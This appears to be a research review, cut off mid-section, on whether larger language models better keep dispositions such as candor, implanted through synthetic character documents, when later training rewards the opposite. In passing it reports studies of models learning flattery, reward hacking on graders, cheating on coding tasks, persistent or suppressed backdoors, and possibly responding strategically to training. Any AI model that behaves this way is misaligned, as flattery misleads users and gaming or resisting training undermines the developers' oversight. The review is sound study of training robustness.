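# Does model size favor what a language model was taught first or the opposing training that comes later?

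## The question and how the balance is measured

A large language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then shape its behavior in further rounds of training. Those rounds can encourage opposing behaviors. Suppose a company wants an assistant that tells people when their business plan is bad. The company generates thousands of articles and stories that describe the model as candid, and trains the model on them. Later it trains the same model on ratings from users, who rate flattering answers higher. The question is how much of the candor remains, and whether more or less of it would remain if the model were ten times larger.

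Both halves of the case have real counterparts. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes telling someone what is hard to hear as a way of "exemplifying care for the person" (Axios, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026). As for the flattery, *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites earlier work in which training for helpfulness pushed models toward agreeing with the user.

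The candor is an implanted disposition, meaning a tendency that a developer deliberately trained into the model at an earlier stage. Later training means any training after that. Scale means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, unless the text specifies data or computing power. Size plausibly affects how well the disposition lasts, because backdoors, which are trained behaviors that appear only when a particular trigger is in the input, have lasted longer in larger models. But a described character may not behave like a backdoor.

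### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and training adjusts the parameters to make the actual token more likely. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better texts. To implant good behavior, they added synthetic documents about AI systems acting well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens in each stage.

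The later training, called post-training, was small by comparison. It began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to imitate the responses in 2.15 million conversations, or about 4 billion tokens over two passes. The model then trained on 270,000 pairs of responses, learning to favor the better one in each pair.

Many developers also use reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL can strengthen only behavior the model sometimes produces, so rewarding flattery could not teach it to a model that never flattered anyone. An implant can therefore slow later RL just by making the rewarded behavior rare at the start.

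Document training, which teaches the model the candor, uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, on synthetic texts that describe a character or its values. Developers call it midtraining when it falls between pretraining and post-training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trains first on fictional stories and documents about Claude's constitution (the company's written account of the character it wants), then with SFT on good answers to difficult questions, and then with RL in a range of environments.

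The texts in such a corpus can describe a behavior or demonstrate it. A declarative description states what the model is like or should do, for instance that it tells users about the flaws in their plans. A demonstration shows the behavior itself, such as a reply to a user's plan pointing out that the rent exceeds the revenue. A text's format doesn't determine which kind it is, since a news article can demonstrate the behavior by narrating an AI system giving that reply. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) limits its documents to what various authorities reward and leaves out how AI models behave, because a model could imitate behavior that the documents depict.

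Descriptions alone can still change behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is graded, without demonstrating it. The rate of such exploits rose or fell depending on the documents. But many corpora mix descriptions with demonstrations. Half of the documents in the corpus that Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* contained worked examples, and it is unknown how much of the strength of a disposition implanted that way comes from demonstration.

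### Opposing, neutral and congruent later training

Later training is opposing if it rewards or demonstrates behavior contrary to what the model was taught first, as the flattery ratings do. It is congruent if it encourages the same behavior, as examples of frank feedback would, and neutral if it concerns something unrelated, such as programming exercises.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the opposing case. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, on a constitution whose rules include avoiding harm, using documents, then SFT, then RL. They then used RL to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. Halfway through this RL, the models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model given the same RL. By the end, the two rates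 were about equal.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the later training was neutral. Researchers trained a model similar to the company's o4-mini on stories of well-behaved AI systems, then gave it reasoning training in mathematics and code but no safety training. The stories still affected its answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled them, but had no consistent effect in more realistic tests. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), the later training was congruent with the earlier training. Researchers first trained models on statements about how a chatbot behaves, then on examples of that behavior. Earlier exposure to the statements helped GPT-4o pick up the behavior, while GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference from its control.

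Survival under one of these conditions is poor evidence about survival under another. Kutasov and colleagues report that the gains from their documents persisted through RL. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that this may be because the RL did not reward the opposite behavior. That seems at least partly right, since a disposition can survive a lot of programming practice and still give way to RL that rewards its opposite. Even in Khursheed and colleagues' own opposing RL, the result depended on where the models were tested. After a second kind of RL, which rewarded cheating in programming tasks, the character-trained models learned to cheat on those tasks, but on short text tasks unlike the training environments they cheated about half as often as the original model.

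Neutral training is also hard to arrange. Seawell and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on documents about compassion for animals and scored 60.2% on a test of moral reasoning about animals. SFT on programming data left the score at 65.2%, which was not significantly different. SFT on general helpfulness data lowered it to 35.7%, though neither dataset targeted animals. When training erodes a disposition it doesn't target, the effect is called wash-out. Seawell and colleagues suggest that the drop came from pressure to agree with the user. If so, an ordinary helpfulness dataset would be neutral for many implanted dispositions but would partly oppose candor.

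### The retained share

It is tempting to read the fall from 60.2% to 35.7% as the amount of compassion lost. But every condition in that experiment starts from the compassion-trained model. A plain Llama model might also have dropped after the helpfulness data, and in that case some of the fall has nothing to do with the implant. To separate the two, an experimenter needs a control model that skips the implant and then gets identical later training. The retained share is the part of the implant's effect that remains:

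$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\text{implanted}_{\text{after}} - \text{control}_{\text{after}}}{\text{implanted}_{\text{before}} - \text{control}_{\text{before}}}$$

"Before" and "after" refer to the later training. In an invented example, the candid model gives frank answers 80% of the time before this training and the control 20%, a gap of 60 points. Both models then get programming practice, which happens to make any model a little franker. Afterwards the candid model gives frank answers 50% of the time and the control 30%, so the gap is 20 points and the retained share is 20/60, or one third. If the control had not been given the programming practice, it would have stayed at 20%, the gap would have been 30 points, and half of the implant would have seemed to survive.

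Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, so their figures allow a rough estimate of the retained share. Before post-training, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned option in 9% of test questions and the control in 45%. Afterwards the rates were 9% and 34%. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25, a retained share of about 70%. This ratio is only approximate because the later figures come from a test with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. It would be odd to call the drop forgetting, since the rate for the model with the added documents stayed the same and the gap shrank only because post-training improved the control.

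The ratio can fail to measure retention when the first gap is small. In the math-problem experiment, the original model gave harmful answers to only 8% of the rewritten requests before the opposing RL, so the character-trained models cannot have been more than 8 points better. Halfway through the RL they were 22 points better. The "retained share" is then more than 2.5, which reflects slower learning of the new behavior rather than retention of the old. The ratio can also fail when congruent training brings both models to the maximum score. Baines and colleagues found that a model midtrained on a set of rules and a control both followed the rules fully once fine-tuning had demonstrated them, so the ratio is zero even though the midtrained model has lost nothing.

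The result also depends heavily on what the control model did while the other model was trained on its documents. In OpenAI's experiment, one model was trained on stories of well-behaved AI, another on stories of badly behaved AI, and a third skipped this step. Both story-trained models scored at least as well as the third on the chat tests. Without the model trained on stories of bad behavior, the benefit would have looked like an effect of the good examples. Similarly, Khursheed and colleagues found that a model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned the harmful behavior about as slowly as the others, so the rule itself did not cause the slowdown. Baines and colleagues partly address this problem by training their control on the same number of tokens of unrelated text.

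The percentages in the formula can also hide changes in individual answers. If twenty frank answers turn flattering and twenty flattering ones turn frank, the average stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts changes item by item, in both directions, and subtracts what random guessing would contribute on multiple-choice tests. The questions in *Alignment Pretraining* offer two options, so random guessing would give 50%, close to the control's original 45%.

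### Taking up more, or losing less

"Scale favors the earlier signal" can mean that a larger model takes up the implant more strongly, or that it loses a smaller share of it afterwards. Those are separate claims, and they can point in opposite directions. Here is an invented pair of models with the rate of candid answers before and after the same flattery training:

| Model | Before: implanted / control | After: implanted / control | Retained share |
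|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% / 20% | 30% / 20% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Large | 90% / 20% | 48% / 20% | 28/70 = 40% |

The large model ends up more candid, but it has also lost the larger share of what it gained from the documents. A company deciding what to release would care mostly about the 48%. The 40% is the relevant number for whether size protects an early disposition against later opposing training, and it can't be calculated from final behavior alone.

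Uptake varies with size in practice. Baines and colleagues midtrained a model with 4 billion parameters on up to 50 million tokens, and its behavior did not change at any amount, while models with 12 billion or more parameters did shift. The smallest model had nothing to retain, so its retained share is undefined. A chart of final behavior against size would still slope upward, and a reader could easily mistake that for evidence that larger models retain more of what they learned.

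### Removal and suppression

A retained share near zero doesn't show whether later training removed the disposition or only suppressed it. If it was removed, restoring it would take as much work as implanting it did. If it was suppressed, something remains in the parameters from which the behavior can return after a change of context or a little more training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an apparent case of suppression, in which training a model to talk like a pirate stopped a backdoor from showing but seems not to have eliminated it.

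What a model writes about its rules is a weaker sign. In the main experiment of Baines and colleagues, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. A charter-midtrained model followed the charter in 90% of test cases when its fine-tuning examples fitted both policies, but in only 13% when 2% of the examples favored cost instead. In conversation, the two versions still recited and endorsed the charter at about the same rate. So the information survived, but this doesn't establish that the behavior would come back easily. After the opposing RL in Khursheed and colleagues' study, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model, so some trace of the rules evidently remained. But when the researchers put the constitution back into the model's instructions,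 harmful answers stayed far above their earlier level.

### What "larger" includes

A model with ten times as many parameters usually differs in other ways too. Developers tend to give larger models more pretraining text, and training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text. If the larger model is trained on more text, a fixed set of candor documents makes up a smaller fraction of it. If the company enlarges the set to compensate, the larger model is trained on more candor documents. In both cases, a difference in how much candor survives may be due to the parameters, the data or the compute.

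A size sweep, which repeats the same experiment on models of several sizes, isolates the effect of size only to the extent that everything else stays fixed. In the voyage experiment, Baines and colleagues varied model size and the number of midtraining tokens separately, although their largest model comes from a different family than the others. In a second experiment, on the rules of an invented programming language, they increased the number of midtraining tokens in proportion to parameters, up to 200 million tokens for a 110-billion-parameter model. Any advantage of the largest model in that experiment could therefore come from its size or from the extra tokens.

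## What theory and forgetting studies predict about size

Researchers have known since the late 1980s that when a neural network learns one task and then trains on another, its performance on the first drops, sometimes to nothing. This is usually called catastrophic forgetting. Most studies of it measure skills, such as classifying images or answering exam questions, so they apply to a disposition like candor only by analogy. The findings on model size also conflict.

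### Capacity and interference

A network keeps everything it has learned in one shared set of parameters. When it trains on flattering replies, each update changes the parameters to make those replies more likely. Some of the same parameters also support its frankness or its ability to write code, and changing them damages those behaviors, which researchers call interference. A larger network has more parameters than the new behavior needs, so it can fit the new examples in more ways, including some that barely change what the old behavior depends on.

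Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, tested how model size affects forgetting, mostly in image classifiers. They pretrained networks on about 14 million images, then fine-tuned them to tell apart five kinds of object (airplanes, cats and so on), and then five other kinds. A vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the original five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%.

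The researchers also tested whether the larger networks forgot less only because they had learned the first five categories better. They cut short the fine-tuning of some pretrained networks, so that these were no more accurate on those categories than networks without pretraining. The pretrained networks still forgot less. Among the networks without pretraining, size made no clear difference. Spare parameters were therefore not enough by themselves, and their benefit depended on how pretraining had set them.

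A possible reason is that pretraining makes a network's representations of different categories overlap less. A network represents each picture internally as a long list of numbers, and Ramasesh and colleagues measured how much these lists overlap between categories. An overlap near zero means that two categories have nearly unrelated representations, so training on dogs should barely affect what the network has learned about airplanes. The average overlap was 0.907 in a network trained from scratch and 0.466 in the pretrained version of the same network. Among pretrained networks, it fell as size increased. This is a correlation, and the researchers offer it only as a partial explanation.

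They also ran a small test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, fine-tuning them on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best combined performance on both kinds of text improved with size. But larger models predict most text better, so this result doesn't show whether they forgot less or learned more.

*Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) challenged the finding that size helps only after pretraining, reporting that wider networks forget less even without it. In 2023 Wenger and colleagues found that this benefit disappeared when the networks trained for longer. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, offer an explanation that reconciles these results. A network can learn a task by making tiny adjustments that leave its internal features almost unchanged, which they call lazy training, or by reworking those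 features, which they call rich training. They trained image networks of many widths under two conventions for setting the initial weights and learning rates. Width reduced forgetting under the convention that makes wider networks train more lazily, but not under the one that keeps feature change constant as width grows.

Graldi and colleagues then repeated Wenger's experiment and found that longer training and fairly large learning rates had moved the networks out of the lazy regime. If language models behave similarly, a short round of SFT at a low learning rate might leave more of the candor in a larger model, while a long round at a high learning rate might erase that advantage. It is unclear whether real post-training is closer to the first case or the second.

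The capacity argument has a bigger problem when applied to opposing training. In these experiments a network can satisfy both tasks at once, because recognizing dogs doesn't require mislabeling airplanes. But a reply to a user's bad business plan can't be both frank and flattering, however much spare capacity the model has. Extra capacity might let a model keep the two behaviors for different situations, such as flattery in chats that resemble the training data and frankness elsewhere. The argument is therefore a decent reason to expect less wash-out in larger models, but a weaker reason to expect them to withstand training that rewards the opposite behavior.

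### The pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. It calls this tendency elasticity and derives it from data compression. A model that assigns probability $p$ to the next token can encode that token in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model that predicts text well also compresses it well. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to encode a huge dataset and a small one together, the total encoding is shortest when the model fits the huge dataset closely and the small one less well.

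Their theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$, such as pretraining text, a much smaller dataset $D_2$, such as examples of safe answers, and a still smaller addition $D_3$ that disturbs the fit to both. Write $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ for how far the model's predictions move away from each dataset. Then, up to a constant factor,

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

The same rule holds for two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less. Suppose a model is trained on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 million tokens of candor documents. There is 10,000 times as much pretraining text, so a little further training would degrade the model's fit to the candor documents about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

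The theorem favors the largest dataset, which is also the earliest because developers pretrain first. The order of training does not appear in the theorem, which assumes that the model compresses all the datasets jointly. An implanted disposition comes before the RL that follows it, but its dataset is tiny compared with the web text. Ji and colleagues did not study character documents, but by their reasoning the candor would resist later training only weakly. If web text contains a lot of flattery, pretraining and the flattery ratings would both push the model toward flattery.

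Their experiments are closer to the question than the theorem is. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, either favorable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Here the positive examples represent the implant, and the negative ones represent the opposing training. Models with more positive training started higher and fell faster. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later. The researchers found the same pattern with more pretraining when they compared versions of a small model, TinyLlama, saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) repeats the size result as background but adds no new evidence for it.

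Larger models lost the implanted behavior sooner, at least at first, but it is much less clear that elasticity is the reason. A model that learns faster from any examples would also drop faster and then level off near the bottom, even without a pull back toward pretraining. Telling the two explanations apart would require training models toward a behavior that is both new to them and far from their pretraining. Every model also received at least 1,000 positive examples, so there is no control from which to calculate how much of the implanted behavior each one retained.

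Ji and colleagues ran another test to show that models resist moving away from pretraining. They saved checkpoints during a round of SFT and collected each checkpoint's answers. Then they trained earlier checkpoints on later answers, and later checkpoints on earlier answers. The second gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. But the earlier answers may just have been easier to predict, which would also lower the loss. The gap in loss was wider in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in the 7-billion one in only four of nine comparisons, so this test gives little support to the idea that resistance grows with size.

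A large early dataset doesn't guarantee that its effects last, either. Ramasesh and colleagues measured their image networks' accuracy on the original pretraining task before and after fine-tuning on pictures of house numbers. The largest vision transformer fell from 47.65% to 30.22%, and the smallest from 27.17% to 0.85%. Size appeared to help the transformers a lot, but the largest ResNet, an image network with a different architecture and 62.6 million parameters, fell from 44.59% to 0.27% despite being pretrained on 14 million images.

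### Studies in which larger or longer-trained models forget more

The argument that size favors the later training starts from the same fast learning that complicates Ji and colleagues' result. If a larger model needs fewer examples to pick up a behavior, then a fixed set of flattering replies will teach it more flattery, making its earlier candor harder to preserve.

Some fine-tuning studies appear to show directly that larger models forget more. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained BLOOMZ models of four sizes on five writing tasks in sequence, including simplifying text and generating headlines. They tested the models' general knowledge before and after this training. Scores fell from their starting level by an average of 9.54% for the model with 1.1 billion parameters and 18.37% for the one with 7.1 billion.

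The knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. All four model sizes ended up close to that, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. The smallest model fell from 27.19% to 23.84% and the largest from 33.08% to 25.61%. The larger models' scores fell further because they started higher, an explanation that Luo and colleagues also suggest.

Their reading comprehension results are more informative, because the models stayed above the guessing rate. These questions also have four options, and subtracting 25 points from each score changes the picture:

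| BLOOMZ size | Before | After | Reported forgetting score | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.77% | 27.28% | 18.04 | 19% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.65% | 30.09% | 24.29 | 29% |
| 3 billion | 48.29% | 31.38% | 27.56 | 27% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.79% | 33.05% | 26.75 | 34% |

The smallest model forgot least by the reported score, but after correcting for guessing, it kept the smallest share of its original ability. I wouldn't put much weight on the new ordering, which rests on one sequence of tasks and one family of models, but it removes most of the reason to cite this study as evidence that size makes forgetting worse. Harmon and colleagues argue for correcting for guessing, but they still list the study in their review as a case where forgetting gets worse with scale.

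Forgetting also differed more between model families than between model sizes. At about 7 billion parameters, the forgetting score for general knowledge was 13.54 for BLOOM and 34.57 for LLaMA. Researchers who switch families partway through a size comparison could easily confuse the effect of family with the effect of size.

The number of parameters that later training changes is another possible confound. Developers often leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that forgetting grows with the number of parameters fine-tuned and the number of update steps, following a shifted power law. The number of parameters fine-tuned is different from model size, since a 70-billion-parameter model with a small LoRA add-on may have fewer trainable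 parameters than a fully fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model.

The evidence on longer pretraining is better. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and gave each the same kind of instruction training. Before instruction training, versions with more pretraining always did better. After instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a science test. It performed at the level of a version with half as much pretraining.

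To find out why, the researchers pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and added random noise of a fixed strength to their parameters. The longer a model had pretrained, the more the same noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate did the same. They explain this with a simplified linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning feature $n$, with strength $\sigma_n$, improves the pretraining loss by $\sigma_n^2$. But it also exposes something new to damage. When noise of variance $\gamma^2$ hits a network with $d$ inputs, the net change in loss from having learned that feature is at least

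$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

For strong features this bound is negative, so learning them may help the final model. Once the features are weak enough that $\sigma_n < 2d\gamma^2$, each new one does more harm than good after the noise, and extra pretraining makes the final model worse.

This effect comes from the amount of training data, but it may also depend on model size. Springer and colleagues did not find the problem in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models could be less prone to it, or these models could have been trained too briefly for it to appear, since 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for them, compared with 3,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

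Ji and colleagues conclude that more pretraining strengthens the pull back toward pretraining, whereas Springer and colleagues find that it makes pretrained knowledge easier to damage. Both studies include a model of around 1 billion parameters pretrained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens. I suspect their seemingly contradictory results reflect the same effect, in which a given amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behavior more after longer pretraining, and so does more damage to what the model learned before, whether in pretraining or in an earlier round of SFT. If so, the results can be explained without any pull back toward pretraining, and an implanted disposition would be easier for later fine-tuning to damage in a heavily pretrained model. The effect is not universal, however, since the image networks in Ramasesh and colleagues' study forgot less with longer pretraining.

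### What reinforcement learning amplifies

The studies so far mostly used SFT or a similar method, and there are reasons to expect RL to change the model less. SFT trains a model on text that someone else wrote. If the model would almost never have produced a particular flattering reply, SFT has to raise the probability of the whole reply, including phrasing and formatting unrelated to flattery. On-policy RL trains the model on its own current outputs, which are already fairly likely, so it can raise the reward by shifting probability between things the model already does. Many developers also add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's outputs drift from the starting model's.

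This should protect habits that don't affect the reward. But if an otherwise candid model flatters even one user in twenty, RL on user ratings can reinforce that flattery.

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, give the clearest view of the role of size because they controlled both the pretraining data and the RL. They trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text mixed with three sets of worked problems, each in a recognizable format. The solutions in TinyGSM are simple Python functions, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are code in a different layout, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose. They then applied RL on grade-school math problems, rewarding only the correct final answer, and tracked which format the models used.

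RL quickly drove each model toward a single format. The 150-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models were both pretrained on all three datasets. The smaller model wrote almost nothing but TinyGSM code within one pass over the RL problems. The larger model converged on prose, even though prose had been its least common format before RL and less accurate than its TinyGSM code. The researchers suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems correctly in prose, while the smaller one relied on simpler code.

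The amount of early data mattered too. One small model was trained on one pass over TinyGSM and four over OpenMathInstruct1. At the start of RL, it wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but it still converged on the TinyGSM format. With twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data, the starting proportions were similar, but the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format and ended up less accurate.

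This experiment shows that model size can change which early behavior survives RL, and that a behavior's starting frequency is a poor guide to the outcome. It doesn't show whether size favors early training over late, because both formats came from early training. For candor, the result suggests asking whether a model can earn the reward while staying candid. A larger model might manage that where a smaller one can't, for example by phrasing criticism so well that users rate it highly, but this is speculation based on a study of answer formats in two model sizes.

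The result also weakens the claim that RL preserves behavior the reward doesn't measure. The reward didn't measure format, but RL eliminated all but one format. With a stronger KL penalty, a 150-million-parameter model kept some prose answers and lost little accuracy.

There is little direct evidence that RL disturbs earlier behavior less than SFT. In Harmon and colleagues' review, most of the SFT studies show high forgetting, and a study of RL from human feedback shows a medium amount. But the review also includes work in which both SFT and RL caused models to forget solutions they had found. These studies differ in their models and tasks, so the ratings are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues compared RL with expert iteration, in which the model generates many answers and then learns by SFT to imitate the correct ones. Expert iteration changed the formats less than RL did, probably because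 each round restarted from the original pretrained model. Expert iteration also used the model's own answers, so the comparison doesn't test SFT on outside text, where the argument for RL is strongest.

### Two rates of loss

A larger model might take up an implant more strongly and also lose it faster. A simple illustrative model shows what would follow. Let the remaining effect of the implant be

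$$E(T) = I e^{-kT}$$

where $I$ is the implant's initial strength, $k$ is the rate of loss and $T$ is the amount of later training in thousands of steps. The numbers here are invented. The small model has $I = 0.5$ and $k = 0.10$, and the large one has $I = 0.8$ and $k = 0.15$.

| Later training (thousands of steps) | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
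| 9.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The curves cross where the two effects are equal:

$$T^* = \frac{\ln(0.8/0.5)}{0.15 - 0.10} \approx 9.4$$

Size appears to favor the implant after 5,000 steps but has the opposite effect after 20,000, so researchers who stop at these different points will draw opposite conclusions from accurate results. The small model has the higher retained share throughout (61% against the large model's 47% after 5,000 steps).

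The crossing point is very sensitive to the rates. If the large model's $k$ were 0.12 instead of 0.15, the curves would cross at about 23,500 steps, and if it were 0.10 or lower, they would never cross. Estimating the difference in rates requires measuring models of every size at several points during the later training. Wenger's finding that longer training erased the advantage of wide networks is consistent with such a crossing.

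Real forgetting probably doesn't follow a single exponential. The performance of Ji and colleagues' larger models fell quickly at first and then slowly. With curves of that shape, a large model could fall behind a smaller one and later come out ahead again. Models that can reason about their training may also respond to it strategically, which no fixed rate of loss would capture.

### Keeping earlier experience in the later training

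The rate of loss also depends on whether later training includes any of the early material. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The agent learns from how often its environment has rewarded each choice. It then moves to an environment that rewards only the task, which is a very pure form of opposing training.

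An invented example shows how memory matters. Suppose an agent has had 100 experiences, 80 of which rewarded good conduct, and it behaves well 80% of the time. If it remembers everything, 60 task-only experiences would lower that to 50% (80 out of 160). With ten times as much early experience, it would take 600. Now suppose it remembers only its latest 100 experiences. About 38 task-only experiences would be enough, however long the early training lasted, because each new experience pushes out an old one.

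Brennan and colleagues derive a general result that, with full memory, deeper early training takes proportionally more opposing experience to reverse, while limited memory weakens this protection. They also point out that violations can increase well before the agent starts breaking the rule most of the time. In the example with full memory, 30 task-only experiences would raise the violation rate from 20% to 38%. Their experiments with small neural networks suggest that retaining earlier experience and the choice of training target both matter there too. The study does not vary the size of a language model, and the researchers caution that their experiments don't establish that the same mechanisms operate in deployed language models.

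For an actual network, remembering early experience usually means mixing some of the old examples into the new training, which is called replay. Replay can have a large effect. Ramasesh and colleagues cite earlier work on the same kind of two-part image task, in which a small network lost close to 40% in accuracy without countermeasures and 5% with replay. A company that keeps some candor documents in later training is changing $k$, possibly by more than a tenfold increase in parameters would. Comparing sizes therefore makes sense only if every model gets the same proportion of old material.

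## Experiments that set descriptions against demonstrations

Documents that describe candor without demonstrating it can protect a model from flattery training only if the model first learns to act on the descriptions. Larger models seem to be better at this, but experiments that directly set descriptions against demonstrations give much weaker support for the claim that descriptions also influence larger models more than smaller ones when the two conflict.

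### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives the international calling code of the country the user names, and Quokka replies to everything with the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. The training data contained no examples of these seven chatbots doing their tasks. The researchers then prompted each model with a chatbot's name and a user's input, without stating the chatbot's task, and checked whether the reply matched the description.

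Training the largest GPT-3 model on a single sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times, raised its share of correct replies from 2% to at most 6%. Using 300 different paraphrases instead raised it to 17%. The researchers then added 50 demonstrations for each of three other chatbots, which they also described but did not test, and accuracy rose to 37%. These demonstrations presumably taught the model that chatbots behave as described.

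The size trend comes from the version with the extra demonstrations:

| GPT-3 size | Average over seven chatbots | Fixed sentence | Calling codes | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 billion | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 6.7 billion | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| 175 billion | 37% | 100% | 60% | 70% |

The average rises steadily with model size, and Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern with a separate set of tasks. But about 70% of the gain between the smallest and largest model comes from two chatbots, which give calling codes and antonyms. Under this prompt, GPT-3 models of every size almost never answered in German as Pangolin. The researchers report that accuracy also improved with size in the LLaMA family, but averaging their scores for the individual chatbots gives about 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 23% for the 13-billion-parameter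 one.

Some of the GPT-3 trend also has little to do with descriptions. A small model may have learned that Aardvark gives calling codes and still not know the code for Zimbabwe. Given enough training data, even the smallest model recalled the descriptions about as well as possible. The smaller models did worse than the larger ones when they had to act on what they recalled, but they also did worse when the prompt spelled out the task, and the ratio between the two scores did not change consistently with size. A small model trained on candor documents could similarly describe itself as candid but fail to notice that the rent in a business plan exceeds the revenue.

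An unplanned result shows that the effect of a description can be fragile. The researchers added one worked example of a different chatbot to the prompt, to hint that the model should act on the descriptions in its training data. With one style of prompt, this cut the largest model's accuracy from 34% to 8% and removed most of the trend with model size. The model may have copied the task in the example, in which case one demonstration in the prompt had more effect than 300 descriptions in the training data.

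Apart from that accident, nothing in these tests opposed the descriptions. The trend is therefore evidence that larger models learn more from descriptions, but it is weak evidence of how much they would retain under opposing training.

### A more recent size sweep

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (*Programming by Backprop*, 2025) compared Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion, and ran some of the same tests on GPT-4o. Their descriptions were short computer programs with invented names. A program specifies what to do with any number but doesn't show the result for a particular one, so it is declarative in roughly the way a statement about a chatbot is.

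In the main experiment, the models first trained on 100 programs and worked examples of running them. They then trained on the code of another 100 programs without examples, and the researchers asked them for the results of running these. Qwen3-14B got 37% right, up from zero before training. For this model, training on the code of one program helped as much as training on up to 100 worked examples. But that comparison doesn't count the first stage, which taught the model how code relates to results.

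Larger models generally did better. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 100 distinct programs was about as accurate on the unseen ones as a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 800. As with the calling codes, some of this advantage probably comes from larger models being better at the task itself, which here is arithmetic.

The comparison between code and prose is more relevant to character documents, which are prose. Plain English descriptions worked less well than code, but the gap was smaller in larger models. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that future models may learn much more from ordinary descriptions. The trend also fits Baines and colleagues' finding that their documents did not change the smallest model's behavior.

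Cook and colleagues also tested whether a description can correct a misleading set of demonstrations. They trained GPT-4o on ciphers that shift each letter by some number of places in the alphabet. When most of the worked examples used a few common shifts, the model did worse on the others. Training on the cipher's code made it more reliable across shifts, and training on both the code and the examples worked best. The demonstrations were correct but unrepresentative, so they never conflicted with the code. The flattery case is harder because the ratings reward replies that the candor documents rule out.

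### Medical advice

In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) made descriptions conflict with demonstrations. Based on Berglund's results, they expected that larger models might rely more on descriptions.

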